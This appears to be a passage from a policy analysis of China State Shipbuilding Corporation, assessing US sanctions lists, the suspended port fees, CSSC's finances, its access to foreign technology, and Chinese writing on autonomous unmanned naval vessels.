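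Chinese military writers disagree about how much control people should give to machines. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the research organization CNA, surveyed 52 articles that Chinese party, state and military media published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most writers wanted people to stay in command, above all of strategy, but expected them to have only limited control over machines in combat. A minority thought that machines would eventually replace people altogether because war will become too fast and complex for humans.

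Two of the writers suggested that people should do the targeting and assign the missions, and that weapons should then carry out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment on their own. Whether such a weapon meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what "targeting" means. If a person has picked the specific target, the weapon is highly automated but does not select targets itself. It does select them if "targeting" means only naming a type of ship and an area of sea. Another writer held that only people can decide when and how to use autonomous systems, and that total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

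Almost 70 percent of these articles came from one newspaper, the PLA Daily. They present ideas about military AI, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that they may not reflect the technology that the PLA is actually developing. Their chapter on the battlefield covers swarms and motherships in general terms and names no Chinese vessel or shipbuilder. RAND (2026) has since assessed the PLA's use of AI as of mid-2025, but it also relied on the PLA's own publications and statements.

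The Chinese government has publicly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defines them extremely narrowly. Partly for that reason, Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA may yet develop weapons that can find and attack people on their own.

The best argument for expecting autonomous attacks is that operators cannot easily communicate with a submerged vehicle to approve an attack. A navy that wants the vehicle to hunt submarines must either authorize it in advance to fire or have it come up to communicate. But a vehicle that lays mines at a position chosen on shore must navigate well and does not need to pick a target. Horowitz describes the size, range, payload and missions of China's vehicles, but not how they would decide to attack. He calls his conclusions "necessarily tentative" because so little information is public.

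### Claims that come from the manufacturer

Some of what analysts report about these vessels probably comes from CSSC's own exhibition stands. Horowitz compares China's 40-metre vehicle with American and Australian ones, and gives it a range of 18,500 kilometres, against 12,000 for the American Orca. He marks the Chinese vehicle's speed as "claimed", but not its range. The range figure probably comes from CSSC, directly or through other writers, because 18,500 kilometres is about 10,000 nautical miles, the surface range CSSC claims for its exhibition models.

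The same comparison lists "highly autonomous operations" among the Chinese vehicle's missions but cites no test. The parade publicity that Defence Blog relayed is also weak evidence of autonomy, because even if the surface boats can identify a ship on their own, the navy may require a person to approve an attack.

CSSC's Zhengzhou Electromechanical Institute also publishes *Shipborne Weapons*, a magazine about naval technology. In April 2026 the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute issued a translation of one of the magazine's articles, about future supply ships for aircraft carriers. Christopher Sharman, the US institute's director, called the article informed but "not authoritative" in a note that Erickson (2026) reposted.

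Sharman's caution was about one article on supply ships, but it should apply at least as much to articles about unmanned vessels. CSSC's engineers know what they can build, and their employer gains if the navy buys it. When they call for armed unmanned boats, they may be describing the navy's plans or trying to change them, and an outside reader usually can't tell which. The CSSC experts whom Cheung and Au cite may well be right that civilian facilities could mass-produce unmanned boats, but much of the work would presumably go to CSSC.

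## Have the restrictions slowed CSSC down?

The restrictions have not visibly slowed CSSC down. Its listed companies earned much more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and new unmanned vessels have kept appearing since the Commerce Department listed the institutes that design them. Whether the lists have kept CSSC from getting any foreign technology is harder to tell, because sales that never happen rarely leave a public record. A crippling effect looks very unlikely, but a modest one would be hard to detect because nobody knows how CSSC would have done without the lists.

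### Do foreign ship orders pay for warships?

*Ship Wars*, a CSIS report, makes the most detailed case that CSSC's commercial business supports the Chinese navy. CSIS used commercial databases, satellite images and Chinese-language sources to sort the 307 Chinese shipyards active between 2019 and 2024 into four risk tiers, based on who owns each yard and whether it is known to build warships.

| Tier | Yards | Share of China's commercial tonnage | Share of the tier's production for foreign buyers |
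|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 17% | 75% |
| 2: other CSSC yards | 23 | 23% | 76% |
| 3: yards of other state-owned firms | 46 | 24% | 58% |
| 4: private and foreign-owned yards | 226 | 36% | 71% |

"Foreign" here means based outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Firms from Singapore bought 20 percent of the top tier's tonnage, Swiss firms 14 percent and French firms 10 percent. Taiwanese firms bought 5 percent, even though these yards also build ships for China's navy. Four of the yards (Dalian, Jiangnan, Hudong-Zhonghua and Guangzhou Shipyard International) launched at least 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, along with 19 million gross tons of merchant ships.

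CSIS argues that building merchant ships makes CSSC's warships cheaper. A yard has to pay for its infrastructure, maintenance and research whatever it builds, and commercial orders cover much of that cost. Only 23 percent of CSSC's revenue came from defence in 2023, compared with an average of 56 percent for major arms companies. CSIS estimates that CSSC made at least $66 billion from ship exports between 2019 and 2024.

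That $66 billion estimate is China's total ship exports, $165 billion, multiplied by CSSC's share of national production, about 40 percent. The method seems fair, since CSSC's yards built about 43 percent of the tonnage sold to foreign buyers. But the figure is revenue, much of which pays for steel, engines and wages. CSIS acknowledges that CSSC's filings give few details on how the company allocates its profits. Outsiders therefore can't trace a French or Swiss payment to a warship, let alone to an unmanned boat.

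CSIS cites shipyard construction as indirect evidence. CSSC is spending $2.6 billion to move Hudong-Zhonghua to a larger site in Shanghai and $2.3 billion to expand its Longxue base in Guangzhou. Both sites build merchant ships as well as warships, so the spending would make some commercial sense even without naval orders.

Naval contracts have in turn supported Chinese yards, keeping them busy after the financial crisis of 2007–08 while foreign competitors shrank or closed. CSIS cites an estimate that an aircraft carrier can give a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. The government also provided at least $132 billion to shipping and shipbuilding between 2010 and 2018. Foreign orders probably reduce the cost of China's navy, but the state has shown that it will fund the yards when those orders disappear.

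Private yards sold almost as large a share of their output abroad as the warship yards did, which suggests that shipping companies choose yards on price and delivery time and care little about military ties.

### Orders, revenue and investors

CSSC Offshore & Marine Engineering is a good test because the Treasury named it individually in 2021. 每日经济新闻's *中船防务：第三季度归母净利润3.17亿元，同比增长146.2%* (2026) puts its net profit for January to September 2026 at 1.15 billion yuan, up 76 percent from a year earlier. The newspaper also reports that the much larger CSSC Holdings made a net profit of 13.4 billion yuan, up 130 percent, on revenue of 131 billion yuan, up 22 percent. CSSC Holdings delivered 145 civilian ships in those nine months. 证券时报's *手持订单超5200亿元，A股造船龙头，最新发声！* puts the order book of China's leading listed shipbuilder, apparently CSSC Holdings, at more than 520 billion yuan. That is about three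 years of work at the 2026 pace.

These results cover parts of the group and came during a boom across the whole Chinese industry. Chinese yards took 81.8 percent of the world's new orders by tonnage in the same nine months, according to industry ministry figures published by China's national radio. In that market, CSSC could lose a few cautious customers without any visible effect on its accounts.

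CSSC's military revenue has held up too. The arms revenues of the eight Chinese companies in the world's top 100 fell by a combined 10 percent in 2024, according to a press release from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reprinted in Human Wrongs Watch's *SIPRI Top 100 Arms Producers See Combined Revenues Surge* (2025). Revenues for the top 100 as a whole grew by 5.9 percent (SIPRI, 2025). SIPRI attributes the Chinese decline to corruption allegations, which led authorities to postpone or cancel major contracts. CSSC was one of only two Chinese firms whose arms revenue grew, according to RNA Media, even though a court had in 2023 sentenced its former chairman, Hu Wenming, to 13 years in prison for corruption. If CSSC's military sales fall in a later year, corruption cases will be at least as plausible a cause as American sanctions.

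The Treasury's ban closed off a source of money that CSSC had used. In 2018 a company in the Cayman Islands issued a bond for CSIC, then a separate group, that raised at least $1 billion and was open to American investors. Yet CSIS found that in March 2025 Americans could still invest in CSSC Holdings through major China funds, held by institutions such as BlackRock and Vanguard. CSSC Holdings also needs outside money less than it used to. Its operations brought in 21.9 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) in cash in the first nine months of 2026, up from 3.1 billion yuan a year earlier.

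### The port fees

None of the three lists stops a foreign shipping line from ordering a ship from CSSC. American port fees were meant to make such orders less attractive. They resulted from an investigation that the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened in April 2024 at the request of several labour unions. In February 2025 the USTR proposed fees that could reach $1 million or more each time a ship from a fleet with Chinese-built vessels entered an American port. CSIS calculated that the ten container lines with the most US port calls would together pay more than $8 billion a year.

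CSIS supported the fees but wanted them to depend on which yards had built a company's ships. In its example, the surcharge equals four times the top tier's share of the company's Chinese-built ships, plus the second tier's share, plus a quarter of the third tier's. A line with 15, 25 and 30 percent of those ships from the three tiers would pay 93 percent on top of the basic fee, while a line with 5, 10 and 35 percent would pay 39 percent. Shipping companies could then cut their costs by switching to a private Chinese yard, which is much easier than leaving China. CSIS also wanted higher fees for future orders than for ships already bought, since a fee cannot deter past purchases.

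In *Ship Wars*, CSIS also recommends broader measures. The US would bar American companies from any financial transaction with CSSC's 35 yards, and its agencies would watch for private yards taking on military work. It would press allies to discourage orders from yards in the top two tiers. It would also put public money into American shipyards, attract South Korean and Japanese investment to them, and help allies build more ships.

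The warship yards would lose few orders under a ban on American transactions, because American companies bought only six of the 434 merchant ships those yards built. Port fees could have a larger effect, since they apply to any shipping line that wants to serve American ports. But a Chinese shipping company could take over the orders foreigners drop. CSIS would still count that as a success, because foreign money would no longer go to the yards. It would do little to slow the navy, though, since the Chinese orders would still cover the yards' fixed costs.

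The fees took effect on 14 October 2025. FreightWaves' *US suspends port fees on Chinese ships* gives the rate as $50 per net ton per voyage, or millions of dollars for a large ship on a typical rotation. Marine Link (2025) put the total at an estimated $3.2 billion a year, well below what CSIS had calculated for the original proposal. Carriers hurried to move Chinese-built ships off American routes or to register vessels in other countries, according to FreightWaves' *USTR asks comments on suspension of port fees*. This shows that the fees could change what shipping companies did with their existing ships, but not that anyone cancelled an order at a CSSC yard.

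The US port fees hardly had time to slow CSSC down. After less than four weeks, the United States suspended them from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China (Federal Register, 2025). As that year ran out, a coalition of shipping, farming, manufacturing and retail groups asked for a permanent suspension (Schuler, 2026, *Broad Industry Coalition Urges Permanent Suspension of Costly U.S. Port Fees*). Opponents of any extension warned that it would weaken the incentive to invest in American shipbuilding. The USTR extended the suspension by two months (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*). As of December 2026, the fees remain suspended, but they could return on 10 January 2027. China has suspended its retaliatory fees until the same date (Xinhua, 2026, *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships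 to January*).

### Access to foreign technology

When the Commerce Department listed CSSC's institutes in 2020, it did not say which American goods they had sought. CSIS does not describe any case since then in which a listed institute failed to get an American component, got one through an intermediary or had to design a replacement. It is unclear how many sales to the institutes the Entity List has stopped.

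The history of China's ship engines is better documented, though it doesn't involve unmanned vessels. The American company General Electric supplied the gas turbine technology for China's first turbine-powered warships from 1985 until the United States restricted such exports after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. In 1993 a Ukrainian company agreed to license its turbine to China and hand over the technical documents. A CSIC subsidiary had a Chinese version by 2004, but the turbine still needed foreign cooling blades and other parts. The US Defense Department did not judge China to be nearly self-sufficient in naval gas turbines until 2018.

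Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The American restrictions failed to keep turbine technology from China's navy, which eventually got the turbines for its most modern destroyers. But China took almost three decades to become nearly self-sufficient, even with a foreign supplier's help. A similar delay in sonar or navigation equipment would matter a great deal to a navy developing unmanned vessels now. CSSC is more likely to face one with parts that few companies make, such as specialized turbine blades, than with cameras and positioning equipment, which many companies in many countries sell.

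European firms have also supplied technology that American firms could not. Between 2001 and 2022, Chinese factories built at least 528 diesel engines for China's navy under licences from two European manufacturers, according to SIPRI data that CSIS cites. The exports were legal because the engines also had civilian uses. In 2023, three years after the Commerce listings, GTT, a French engineering firm that designs containment systems for gas tankers, signed a partnership covering twelve CSSC subsidiaries. GTT also had contracts with the US Defense Department.

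In the clearest recent refusal, Germany blocked a CSSC turbine subsidiary from buying the gas turbine business of MAN Energy Solutions in July 2024, out of concern that the technology would help China's navy. CSIS does not connect the decision to the American lists. But the subsidiary's attempt to buy the business in 2023 shows that CSSC still wanted foreign turbine technology six years after the Pentagon had called China nearly self-sufficient, so cutting off access might still do CSSC some harm.

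### Unmanned vessels since the listings

The JARI-USV-A was in the water less than four years after the Commerce Department listed the institute that designed it. CSIS identified a new unmanned surface vessel, an experimental drone carrier and a submarine without a sail (the tower on top of the hull) in satellite images of the Longxue base from January 2025. CSIS thinks the submarine could instead be a large unmanned underwater vehicle. More new types followed in 2025 and 2026.

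So the listings did not stop the work, but they may have slowed it, made it more expensive or left the vessels with worse sensors. Satellite images would not show any of these effects. CSSC may also have bought parts for the first hulls before it was listed. Most of these craft look like prototypes, which a state company can build a few at a time with whatever parts it can find. A shortage would be more likely to appear in series production, when a yard needs the same component for dozens of boats.

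### Are the lists worth having?

The best argument for the lists is that they make things harder for CSSC while doing little harm to the United States. An institute that can't order an American sensor openly must pay a middleman, accept a worse product or spend engineers' time on a copy. Sceptics can answer that the PLA has plenty of other suppliers, since CSET found that most of the research institutions and private firms winning its AI contracts were under no US sanctions. An unlisted company could buy the sensor and build it into something it sells to CSSC, and the American exporter might never find out. That possibility casts doubt on the lists' reach, though it could equally justify adding more companies to them.

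Evidence from shipping suggests that the restrictions have not made companies avoid CSSC more than the rules require, although wider caution among investors and contractors is plausible. A bank or a parts maker, for example, may avoid the whole group because checking each of its units is too much trouble. But Evergreen, the Taiwanese line, kept buying from the warship yards, and QatarEnergy signed a contract worth nearly $6 billion with Hudong-Zhonghua in 2024, years after all three departments had listed CSSC or parts of it.

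Critics can add that CSSC's main military customer is the Chinese state, which will keep buying warships despite US disapproval. CSIS, however, expects slower economic growth to squeeze China's budget, making foreign revenue more important to the navy. If that is right, the lists restrict the wrong thing, because they don't cover foreign ship orders. CSIS more or less accepts this point when it calls for port fees and pressure on allies, though it expects most allies to be less willing to act than the United States.

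The lists may prove most important as a basis for other rules. The Pentagon's contracting bans of 2026 and 2027 rely on the 1260H List, and Congress could attach heavier penalties to the same names without investigating CSSC again. So far, though, the measures that might hurt CSSC more have become bargaining chips in trade talks with Beijing. The suspensions of the port fees and the Commerce Department's affiliates rule both end around 10 January 2027, and what happens next will probably depend more on those talks than on what CSSC builds.
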